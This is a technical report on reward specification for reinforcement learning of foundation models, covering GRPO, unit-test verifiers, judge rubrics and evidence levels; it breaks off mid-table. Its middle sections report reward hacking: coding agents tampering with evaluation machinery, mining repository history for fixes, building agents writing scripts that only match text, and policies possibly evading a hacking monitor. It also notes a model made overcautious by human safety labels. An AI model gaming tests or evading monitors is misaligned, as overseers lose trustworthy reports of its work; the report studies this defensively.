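# Forms of reward specification for foundation models and what each one guarantees

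## What a reward is, the four forms it takes, and five kinds of evidence for it

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system attempts a task, a procedure turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more frequent. Developers apply it to foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots and coding agents, after those networks have learned from broad collections of text, images or code. Reward specification is the choice of the procedure that produces the reward. The procedure may be a program, another model that scores the attempt, a set of recorded preferences, or a network trained to predict such preferences.

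The training algorithm has access only to the numerical reward, not to what the designer wanted, so a mistake in the procedure that computes the reward becomes part of what the model learns.

### From a prompt to an update

A small programming task can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The prompt is to write a function that takes a list of date ranges and merges those that overlap. Given 1–5 March, 4–9 March and 20–22 March, the function should return 1–9 March and 20–22 March. The prompt does not specify whether a range ending on 5 March should be merged with one beginning on 6 March.

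The model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) apply the standard terms to a language model in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy gives every possible next token a probability. One complete attempt at the task is a rollout, also called a trajectory when the model uses tools or acts in an environment.

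Training repeats a loop in which the policy generates several rollouts for a prompt, an evaluator gives each one a reward, the algorithm updates the model's parameters, and the updated model generates the next batch. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers how engineers run such training, points out that every update changes the outputs the evaluator scores next, so an error in the feedback can affect later learning as well as the current step.

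How does a list of rewards become an update? A common answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and computes a group-relative advantage:

advantage of rollout i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one. *Focal Reward* (2026), which applies the same formula to rewards from written criteria, states that all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If a good function contains a pointless comment, the update therefore reinforces the comment along with the code.

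Suppose the policy writes the date-range function eight times, and two versions pass every test. The two successes receive reward 1 and the six failures 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Real runs are larger. To train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step. It also subtracted a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, a common way to limit the optimisation.

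If all eight versions fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the formula would divide zero by zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a policy with probability p of success produces a unanimous group of size G with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. They also prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the GRPO update for a prompt equals σ times a contrast between the right and wrong rollouts, so an evenly split group gets the largest multiplier and a unanimous group gets zero.

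Of two popular variants, Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean from the reward but does not divide by σ, and DAPO discards groups in which σ is zero. Dividing by σ gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than their raw success rates would. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the estimate of how good a rollout is remains biased when only mixed groups count, with or without the division.

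The formula also matters for the choice of reward because it ignores the scale of the rewards and keeps only their relative positions within the group. If a judge gives seven versions of the function 0.80 and the eighth 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as one success in a group with seven failures. A 0.01 difference caused by noise in the judge therefore affects the policy as strongly as the difference between working and broken code. Under Dr. GRPO, the same 0.01 difference would yield an advantage below 0.01.

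### Proxies and reward hacking

Every procedure measures a proxy, a computable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as "a good date-range function". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true, unobserved objective as r* and the proxy reward as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. A constant gap would be fairly harmless, but the gap tends to grow during training. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, better outputs usually earn higher proxy rewards. Later, optimisation moves the policy toward unusual outputs, of which the evaluator's designers or its training data had few examples, and superficial correlates of quality can dominate the scores of those outputs.

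*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is not hackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). Leaving things out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but only if together they matter no more than any single thing left in.

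They also describe a well-known case from a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Practitioners use "reward hacking" more broadly, for any high reward that a policy obtains without fulfilling the designer's intent. True performance need not fall. For example, a model that cannot write the date-range function hacks the reward if it edits the test file so that every test passes, even though its honest attempt would also have failed. Reward hacking is one kind of false positive, in which a wrong output earns reward and the wrong behaviour becomes more likely. The opposite error is a false negative, in which a right output earns no reward and the right behaviour becomes less likely. The algorithm updates the policy on both errors just as it would on correct verdicts.

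### One task, four forms of reward

The simplest form of reward for the date-range function is a program. An engineer writes twelve unit tests, each of which calls the function with one input, such as an empty list, a range inside another, or ranges in the wrong order, and compares the result with the expected answer. A program that checks outputs in this way is called a verifier. The engineer must also decide how to combine the twelve results into one number. A function that fails one test gets 0 if the reward requires every test to pass, or 0.92 if the reward is the share of tests passed. This kind of reward takes little compute, is repeatable, and can be inspected. But it covers only the twelve inputs, so a function that merely stores the twelve expected answers gets the full reward. The tests may also produce a false negative. For example, a test that requires adjacent ranges to stay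 separate fails a sensible function that joins them, even though the prompt didn't specify which to do.

A second form is a score from a judge model, a language model prompted to grade outputs. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria. A five-item rubric might give weight 4 to correct merging, 2 to handling unsorted input, 2 to leaving the caller's list unchanged, 1 to readable names, and 1 to a comment that explains the treatment of adjacent ranges. The reward is typically the weighted average of the grades, each between 0 and 1, as in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on agents that write research reports. If the judge awards 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.5 to the five items, the reward is 7.5 out of 10, or 0.75. The rubric covers qualities that the tests miss, such as readability. But the grade for correct merging is now the opinion of a model that has read the code and may never have run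 it.

Preference labels compare outputs without scoring them. An annotator, human or model, looks at two versions of the function and records "A is better than B", perhaps because both pass all twelve tests and A is half as long. The label doesn't show whether A is good or only less bad. An algorithm can learn from such pairs directly, as Direct Preference Optimization does, so *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls the reward in this case implicit. GRPO needs a number for every rollout, so anyone using it with preference labels must first convert them to numbers.

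Engineers usually convert preference labels into a reward by training a reward model. They collect many labels across many tasks and train a network to score the preferred output in each pair higher than the rejected one. The network can then score outputs that no annotator has compared, giving, say, 1.3 to one version of a date-range function and −0.4 to another. The designer writes down no criteria, so the scores depend on whatever regularities the network learned from the labels. If annotators tended to prefer code with more comments, the number of comments may affect the score.

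This report adapts its division into program, score, preference label and learned model from *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a review of robot and game research that also supplies the five kinds of evidence discussed below. Pan and colleagues instead distinguish rule-based rewards, model-based rewards and self-reward, in which the policy scores its own outputs. Wu separates rewards for a final outcome from rewards for intermediate steps, a distinction that applies within all four forms. The fourfold division is convenient here because each form fails at a different point: programs in their tests, scores in the judge's reading, preference labels in the annotator's choice, and learned models in the network's extrapolation.

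Large training runs mix the forms. In *DeepSeek-R1*, programs checked answers to mathematics and coding problems, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 preference pairs labeled by a judge model. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

### Training the model, or letting the model write the reward

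Research on rewards and foundation models covers two activities that are easy to confuse. In the first, the foundation model is the policy. It writes the date-range function, and training uses the reward to update it. In the second, the foundation model stays fixed and supplies the reward for a different learner, often a small network that controls a simulated robot. A designer describes the task in words, and a language model writes a reward program that, for example, gives a higher reward as the robot's hand gets closer to a cup. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot's controller on that program. A vision-language model can also score camera images of the robot or compare two of them.

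The four forms occur in both activities, but evidence from one carries over to the other only with care. A small controller takes so little compute to train that developers can train it dozens of times, once for each candidate reward, and a simulator can be used to check whether the cup left the table. Few developers can retrain a large language model twenty times to compare twenty rewards, and there is no independent measure of success for much of what they want from it. The opportunities for hacking also differ. A robot controller can exploit a bad camera angle, but it cannot write a paragraph that persuades the judge, as a language model can.

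### Five kinds of evidence

A reward that looks reasonable may have had almost no testing. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a five-level framework for tracking what has been shown about a reward. The framework is meant for cases where a foundation model helps design rewards for another agent, and it explicitly excludes methods whose main purpose is to train or align the foundation model itself. However, the definitions do not depend on which model or agent is learning, and they fit the date-range task well.

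- Format validity is evidence that the surrounding system can parse the reward, or the material the reward reads. The test file has to be legal code that calls the function by its right name. With the rubric, the judge's reply has to contain five grades in the agreed layout.
- Execution validity is evidence that the reward runs on real inputs and returns usable numbers. A submitted function may loop forever, a judge service may be unavailable, and a careless formula may divide by zero.
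- Semantic validity is evidence that the reward rises and falls with true success on given examples. An engineer can take a correct function, remove the step that sorts the ranges, and see whether the reward drops, then rename the variables and see whether it stays put.
- Behavioural validity is evidence that a model trained hard on the reward does what the designer intended. Only a training run can supply it. After thousands of updates, either the policy's functions merge ranges correctly on new inputs or they have come to exploit the twelve tests.
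- Structural assurance is a property of the reward that someone has proved, or that holds by construction, under stated assumptions. The share of twelve tests passed lies between 0 and 1 for every function anyone could submit, provided the tests run and the counting code is sound.

The review treats the levels as complementary layers of evidence, not as a ladder in which each level includes those below it. A reward with a proven formal property may still measure the wrong thing, while excellent behaviour on a benchmark may come from a reward with no formal property at all. The framework keeps one kind of evidence from being mistaken for another. A high rate of generated reward programs that compile is evidence of format and perhaps of execution. Agreement between a judge's scores and human ratings is semantic evidence, but it cannot replace a training run, because training changes which outputs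 the judge sees. The review describes concluding that a reward is correct because the policy's score improved as one of the most common errors in the field.

Only structural assurance is a guarantee in the strict sense, meaning a statement about all cases that meet its assumptions, including outputs nobody has yet produced. Semantic, behavioural and execution evidence comes from samples. An engineer who has tried fifty faulty functions knows only how the reward scores those fifty, and a policy that behaved well for 1,000 updates may start exploiting the reward at update 1,500 or under another random seed. Parsing a fixed test file once settles whether its format is valid, but doesn't show what rewards it will give. A judge model writes a new reply each time, so the fact that some replies parse doesn't guarantee that later ones will, unless something forces them into the right layout.

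Because the standard of proof is strict, the properties that meet it tend to be modest. The bound between 0 and 1, for example, holds even if the twelve tests are badly chosen. A more substantial example from the review is potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards in a form that, under certain conditions, leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged. If the original reward was a poor proxy, the shaped reward is still optimized by the same policy, so shaping doesn't correct the proxy. Structural assurance can limit the damage a mistaken reward does, but it cannot show that the designer chose the right thing to measure.

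### Two other schemes

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, studies rewards for coding agents, the setting that the review leaves out. It judges a verifier by scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A scalable verifier is cheap enough to produce the amount of signal training needs. A faithful one reflects the user's real intent, and a robust one remains reliable on varied and adversarial inputs as the policy grows stronger. In the team's view, most existing methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. Judge models are scalable and faithful but can be exploited, and expert human review is faithful and robust but too expensive to scale. The labels are rough (a judge that misreads code is not very faithful either), but the scheme gives cost the same weight as correctness.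 The five levels do not include cost, which the review accounts for separately.

Zhang and colleagues apply their scheme only to programmatic verifiers, and divide it into execution reliability, specification adequacy and verifier integrity. Execution reliability requires that a check produce a valid result under the intended conditions, so that a crashed test machine does not count as a wrong answer. Specification adequacy requires that the conditions for passing capture the task, which for the date-range function means that the twelve tests are the right ones. These two closely resemble the review's execution and semantic validity. Verifier integrity requires that the policy be unable to tamper with the checking mechanism. The review has no separate level for this, and tampering would show up there, if at all, as a failure of behavioural validity. It deserves separate attention for an agent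 that can edit files and run commands, because even perfect tests give little assurance if the agent can write to the directory that holds them. For learned evaluators such as judges and reward models, the survey instead considers systematic bias in the scores, uncertainty in single judgments, and reliability as the policy's outputs change.

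## Writing the reward as a program

In language-model training, most reward programs compare a final answer with a known one, run code against tests, or check for features the prompt explicitly asked for.

### Answers, tests and explicit instructions

Answer matching suits problems with one short answer, such as school mathematics. The program has to find the answer in reasoning that may be several pages long, so the prompt includes an instruction to put the answer in a marked place. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the answer goes after four hash signs, and for the harder MATH collection it goes inside a LaTeX box. The program extracts the text at that place, removes characters such as spaces and currency signs, and compares the result with the reference answer.

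Comparing answers character by character is too strict because 0.75 and 3/4 are the same number, so a better verifier converts both to values first. To check that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, a program can subtract one from the other in a computer algebra system and check whether the result simplifies to zero, or evaluate both at several random points and compare the values. Whether 3.14 should match π, or "12" should match "12 cm", depends on what the problem's author wanted, so no single rule is correct for every problem.

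The way a program extracts answers can affect a model's score more than the model's mathematical ability does. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B under several reward systems on problems from both collections, mixed with coding, translation and chat. With any of three learned reward models, its GSM8K score fell from 32% to zero because it had begun to put every answer in a box. With a numeric-match program as the reward for mathematics, the score rose to 95.3%. These swings probably reflect, in large part, whether the answer appeared where the evaluation program searched for it, since arithmetic ability can hardly explain changes of that size.

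For code, the program extracts the function from the reply and runs unit tests on it under a time limit in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. The tests check behaviour rather than text, so two date-range functions with no lines in common receive the same reward if they return the same values.

Checkers for explicit instructions are simpler still. Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of exactly three paragraphs that begins "Dear neighbours" and avoids the word "unfortunately". One checker counts the paragraphs, a second checks the opening, and a third searches for the forbidden word. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,887 such constraints from about 5,000 instruction-following prompts. Nearly a third required the text to contain a given word or phrase, 22% fixed the number of paragraphs, and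 18% fixed the opening. The reward is the share of checks that the text passes, so a letter that breaks one of three rules gets 0.67.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on rewards from programs like these. The name comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024. Its developers applied the method to mathematics problems with known answers and to instructions with checkable constraints. DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous two months later. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits DeepSeek-R1 with showing that reward alone can develop reasoning. Verma also distinguishes RLVR, which uses a program as the judge, from preference tuning, which uses a learned judge.

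Much of the growth since then has been in coding agents, which work inside a whole repository instead of writing a single function. According to *The Verification Horizon*, tasks built from real repositories have become a major source of synthetic coding data for foundation models, and developers widely regard test results as the most reliable reward for these tasks. The supply of such tasks has grown quickly. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. In February 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* described 100,000 tasks, and *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) described 807,693 in many programming languages, about 330 times as many as SWE-Gym.

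These tasks are not used only for reinforcement learning. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* used its tasks to collect 71,498 good trajectories, then fine-tuned a model to imitate them. Alibaba's Qwen team, which built SWE-Universe, used its tasks both for an earlier stage of training and as a source of reward.

### From a merged change to a reward

SWE-Universe builds training tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code repository, often linked to an issue that describes a bug. For example, a calendar library's function for merging date ranges might fail when the ranges are out of order, and a contributor might submit a pull request that adds a line to sort them and a new test with unsorted input. Chen and colleagues' pipeline would turn this pull request into a task as follows.

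1. Filters reduce 33.3 million pull requests from 2021–2025 to about a million. They drop very large changes and those without recognisable tests, and favour those linked to an issue.
2. A language model splits the change into a fix patch (the sorting line) and a test patch (the new test).
3. The pipeline restores the repository to its state before the fix and applies only the test patch. The library is still broken, but it now contains a test that exposes the bug.
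4. A building agent, which is a language model with a command shell, installs whatever the library needs and writes a script named evaluation.sh. The script runs the contributor's tests or, if they have no easy entry point, a test that the agent writes itself. It reports pass or fail through its exit code, so the same interface works for Python, Rust or Java.
5. The pipeline runs the script twice. It must fail on the broken repository and pass once the fix patch is in place. If it doesn't, the agent receives the result and tries again, up to a limit of, for example, 100 turns. On a held-out set of pull requests, this loop raised the rate of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

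During training, the policy receives the issue and the broken repository and edits the code. The script then checks the edited code, and its result becomes the reward.

The requirement that a script fail before the fix and pass after it is itself a proxy, and building agents game it. An agent can meet it with a script that searches the source file for the text of the fix, without running any of the library's code. In one of the paper's examples, the script for a bug in a Scala project only searched for certain code structures, which an incorrect patch could also contain. The pipeline therefore has a language model inspect every script and reject those that match text instead of executing code. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, 85.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts produced a script that met the requirement, but only 75.6% also passed the inspection. About 12% of its apparently successful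 scripts therefore failed the inspection. Qwen's own specialised builder had a smaller gap, 82.5% against 78.4%.

Validation establishes that the script runs, that it separates one broken version from one repaired version, and that at least one solution earns the reward. In terms of the five kinds of evidence, this is execution validity plus semantic evidence from two examples, both from the same pull request. The policy will submit many other patches, and the script can misjudge them. A patch that sorts only lists of three ranges passes if the test happens to use three. The script can also reject a correct patch if the test calls a helper function by a name that only the original contributor knew.

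*The Verification Horizon* describes real mismatches between task descriptions and tests, including issues that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that expect a typo in the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tests in their dataset do not match the task descriptions, which can cause correct solutions to fail and incorrect ones to pass.

### When a model decides what to measure

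A model writes the scripts in SWE-Universe, but a human contributor's tests usually determine what they measure. In RLAR, an agent built on GPT-5 chooses the reward for each training prompt. It first checks whether the existing collection of reward tools includes a suitable one. If not, it either downloads a reward model from a public repository or writes a verifier in Python. To write a verifier, it lists up to five possible measures, picks one, and implements it as a function that takes the prompt, the response and a reference answer and returns a number.

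The agent wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran. A script counted as running if it returned a number on one minimal, made-up input, which shows only that it executes. The scripts' names suggest why more testing was needed. The rule-based tools include "Politeness_Constraint", "Clarity" and "Novelty" as well as "Exact_Numeric_Match" and "Passes_Unit_Tests". A model that can write any program will also write programs for qualities that no simple program measures. A short rule for politeness, for example, can hardly do more than look for words such as "please".

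RLAR's training results are good but provide little evidence about these scripts. On Qwen3-8B, the system beat a hand-designed set of rewards on LeetCode programming problems by 23.3% to 8.5% and came slightly behind it on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues attribute its advantages to additional test cases and stricter format checks in the generated rewards. Yet they report that 96.4% of reward calls went to learned reward models, although mathematics and code make up about half of the training set as they list it. Removing the code-writing component lowered the scores on GSM8K and LeetCode, so the scripts seem to matter where the system uses them, but they supply a small part of the training signal.

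Weng and colleagues give the model much less freedom. Their system first extracts constraints from the prompt into a structured form that allows only certain types, such as word counts, required phrases, list formats and punctuation rules. A second step turns each constraint into a short Python checker. The system leaves requirements about meaning, style or factual accuracy to model-based scores. Separating extraction from code generation also offers some protection against text in the prompt meant to make the code generator write harmful code.

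To test whether the checkers make the reward more reliable, the team sampled 16 responses to each of 100 prompts and scored the same responses ten times, with and without the checkers in the reward. Three measurements improved:

| Measurement | Without checkers | With checkers |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked response satisfies every checker | 48.0% | 69.5% |
| A response that passes fewer checkers ranks above one that passes more | 14.8% | 3.1% |
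| A response's advantage changes sign between scorings | 18.6% | 11.8% |

The top two rows are close to circular because they measure agreement with the checkers. Adding the checkers to the reward should improve both rows even if the checkers are wrong. The last row is more informative. When an advantage changes sign, training would reinforce a response after one scoring and discourage it after another. The checkers made sign changes rarer, which is useful, but a consistently mistaken checker could have the same effect. The team kept only prompts on which the checkers disagreed about the responses, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary prompts.

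Training provides better evidence. In a controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the checkers to otherwise identical rewards raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 65.7% to 69.2%, and on the harder IFBench from 19.3% to 21.3%. Both tests also grade responses with programs, so the gains show that the policy got better at what the checkers are meant to teach, which is following instructions that a program can check.

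### Free code or a fixed template

Two robotics papers from 2023 faced the same choice and took different approaches. In *Language to Rewards*, a language model turns an instruction into a description of a motion, then sets the parameters of reward terms that engineers defined in advance. To make a four-legged robot sit, it might set a target height and angle for the torso. In *Text2Reward*, the model receives a compact Python description of the robot and its surroundings and writes the whole reward function itself. For opening a drawer, it might combine the distance from the gripper to the handle with how far the drawer has moved.

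A template limits what can go wrong, because engineers can examine each type of term once and later rewards only change its values. Templates also suited earlier models, which struggled to write syntactically correct code, according to *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026). But a template cannot express a requirement that its designers did not foresee. If the list of constraint types has no entry for rhyme, a request for a rhyming couplet gets no checker, even if one would be easy to write. A template also doesn't guarantee correct values, since the model may read "about 200 words" as a demand for exactly 200.

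Unrestricted code removes the limit on what a reward can express, but each new program needs its own test. GRACE, a system from Apple, tests programs against recordings of an expert performing a task. A language model receives the recordings, without a description of the task, and writes candidate reward functions. GRACE measures how well each candidate assigns high values to the expert's states and low values to others, and gives the model the worst-scored states so that it can rewrite the code. It then trains a controller on the best candidate and adds the controller's attempts to the negative examples. On four simulated walking and hopping tasks, controllers trained on rewards that GPT-4o wrote this way reached 77% to 97% of the return of controllers trained on the true reward. The search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

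Whether to let a model write the reward code freely seems to depend more on the quality of the available test than on the capability of the model. Sapora and colleagues had expert recordings, and SWE-Universe has a broken and a repaired repository for every script, so a model can write freely in both cases. RLAR had only one made-up input per script. When a developer can't get more evidence than that, a template that someone has checked carefully is safer.

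### What programs are good for

Programs take less compute than model judges. Weng and colleagues measured an average of 313 seconds per training step with rule-based rewards. Scoring every response with a 35-billion-parameter judge raised this to 563 seconds, or 449 when scoring overlapped with generation. A faster judge reduced it to 337 seconds. These times don't account for the additional hardware that ran the judges. Repository tests take an amount of compute between the two, since every rollout needs its own working copy of the software.

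Programs also return the same verdict on the same output, unless a test crashes or times out. People can also read them, which Sapora and colleagues make a main argument for using code over neural reward models. Readability helps most when there are few programs, because an engineer can read twelve tests and notice a missing case. SWE-Universe has 807,693 scripts, too many for people to read, so it uses a language model to look for the fake ones. At that scale, the "verifiable" reward already depends partly on a model's judgment, made before training starts.

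The main argument against writing rewards as programs is that they cover only the part of the intent that someone can compute. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their own checkers cannot assess factual accuracy, sound reasoning or deeper requirements of the context. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward ranks responses, adding checkers to model-based scores raised the result for precise instruction following from 68.3 to 71.0. The overall result rose only from 84.7 to 85.1, and the mathematics and safety results did not change. If the checkers were the only reward, a letter with the right opening, three paragraphs and no forbidden word would earn the full reward even if it made no sense.

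### Are programs hard to game?

Developers often prefer programs because they expect them to resist reward hacking. They are partly right, since a confident tone or a long explanation has no effect on a numeric comparison. In the RLAR experiments, Qwen3-8B trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs about twice as long as the same model trained on the hand-designed rewards, which used programs for mathematics and code. Those rewards also included learned models for chat and translation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using programs, but it is consistent with the general observation that model judges tend to favour length.

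A reward program's condition can be easier to meet than the intent behind it. For example, a policy can add a required keyword to any sentence or reach a word count by padding. In a book about training against programs, Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Agents have many more opportunities to game a test because they can act on the environment in which it runs. *The Verification Horizon* tracked a Qwen model's behavior during training on repository tasks. The team had already removed later commits that could reveal the fix and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. The model still searched the repository history in 21% of trajectories, tampered with the evaluation machinery in 8%, and retrieved some form of the finished solution in 4%. Trajectories with tampering passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall, perhaps because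 the model tampered on tasks it could not solve. The pass rate was 72% when the model retrieved a solution.

The team built a monitor that checks each trajectory for suspicious behaviour, such as opening the original pull request. Across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repository tasks, a model trained without the monitor passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks, but the monitor flagged about four in ten of those passes (28.6% of all tasks). When the team penalised flagged behaviour during training, the pass rate fell to 61.1%, but flagged passes fell to 0.6% of all tasks and unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

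These numbers depend on the monitor's definition of hacking. Some flagged trajectories may have contained honest solutions, and a policy trained against the monitor may have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not detect, which is why the team updates the list of suspicious patterns during training. Even allowing for large errors, the results contradict the idea that a reward is safe from gaming because a program computes it. That idea holds best for a program that compares a fixed piece of text with an answer the policy cannot obtain. It is much weaker for an agent with a shell, which can use the tests, the repository's history or any network connection to pass without fixing the bug.

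## Scoring outputs with a judge model or a rubric

No practical program can check whether medical advice is clear and complete, or whether a web page looks right, so developers often use a judge model's grade as the reward for such qualities. Judges also help when a question has a definite answer that can be worded in different ways. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4% across a wider range of subjects.

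### From a prompt to a score

The judge's prompt contains the original task, the output and grading instructions, often with a list of criteria or a reference answer. The judge may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict in a fixed format, and a program then extracts the score. In the simplest version, the judge gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1.

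The reward can also come from the judge's confidence. Su and colleagues gave a judge the question, a reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and told it to reply 1 if the response was correct and 0 if not. They tried both this pass-or-fail reward and a soft one based on the probability that the judge assigned to its reply. A 1 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.8, and a 0 with probability 0.7 gives 0.3. Soft rewards separate outputs that would otherwise tie, but GRPO then magnifies small differences in reward, including those that are only noise.

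A reference answer makes the judge's work easier, because it only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. On college-level questions from many subjects, the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, though two judges can make the same mistake. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 62.7% on mathematics when trained with the 72-billion-parameter judge, 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 57.2% with a rule that searched the response for the reference answer. But the larger judge also graded the final test, so part of its advantage may come from training the policy to satisfy that particular judge.

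### Marking a rubric item by item

The five-item rubric for the date-range function can give a misleading total when each item is marked separately. For example, version A of the function merges ranges correctly, but it sorts the caller's own list, names its variables a and b, and has no comment. Version B works on a copy and has clear names and a helpful comment, but it keeps the wrong end date when one range lies inside another, so 1–9 March and 3–5 March become 1–5 March.

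| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping ranges correctly | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Handles unsorted input | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the caller's list unchanged | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses readable names | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the treatment of adjacent ranges | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The working function and the broken one, B, tie because B earns every point except those for its main purpose, merging. In Weng and colleagues' system, the judge answers "yes", "part" or "no" to each item, and "part" earns half marks. A judge might well give B a "part" for merging, since B handles most overlaps, and B would then win by 0.80 to 0.60.

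Developers can raise the weight of the first item or replace the average with a different rule. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric rewards, describes a system that gives a reward only when an output meets every criterion. Under that rule, both versions would score 0, and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from. Another system grades the remaining items only if the factual result is correct, so A would score 0.60 and B would score 0.

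The judge can also receive the whole rubric and return a single score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) calls this implicit aggregation, and calls taking a weighted average explicit aggregation. With implicit aggregation, the judge may treat a failed merge as fatal even if no one wrote a rule for it, and scoring takes one call where marking each item separately may take five. But the developer can't see which items produced the score.

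### From written principles to rubrics

Analytic rubrics come from education, where examiners adopted them to counter the halo effect, in which one impressive quality raises the marks for all the others. Their use as rewards grew out of AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compared responses according to written principles, and developers trained a reward model on its choices. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a more direct early approach for agents in games and negotiations. Kwon and colleagues had users describe the behaviour they wanted, and a GPT-family model scored the agent's behaviour against the description. This required frequent model calls during training, and someone had to translate the agent's behaviour into text.

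Written principles can be vague. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) points out that an instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what harm is. Incomplete instructions caused a similar problem for human annotators. In one OpenAI experiment on self-harm requests, some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

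OpenAI instead broke its safety policy into propositions that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".

1. A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers tuned its prompts by hand on 518 responses that they had labelled themselves.
2. A linear formula turns these probabilities into a score. To set its weights, the researchers had a model write responses of known quality for the same prompt, such as an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with forbidden content, and fitted the weights so that the scores reproduced this order.
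3. Training adds the score to the output of a reward model for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature computed from the grader's probabilities, and each w is the fitted weight of that feature. Between 18 and 23 features applied, depending on whether the policy should refuse outright, refuse with care or comply.

The method depends heavily on the grader. Average accuracy on the propositions was 43.8% for the smallest grader and 93.6% for the largest. The trained model scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety with usefulness. A model trained on human safety feedback, which refused too many harmless requests, scored 91.7. However, a baseline trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so most of the gap exists because the human labels made the other model overcautious.

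### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI's propositions applied to whole categories of requests, whereas Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI gave every prompt its own rubric. For a medical prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, the rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and fewer points for each of four other items.

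The team's most direct comparison used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They held out 1,000 conversations for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 others. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the policy. Only the instructions to the judge changed between runs. The rubrics came from either physicians or OpenAI's o3-mini, and the judge used implicit aggregation.

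| Training signal | HealthBench score |
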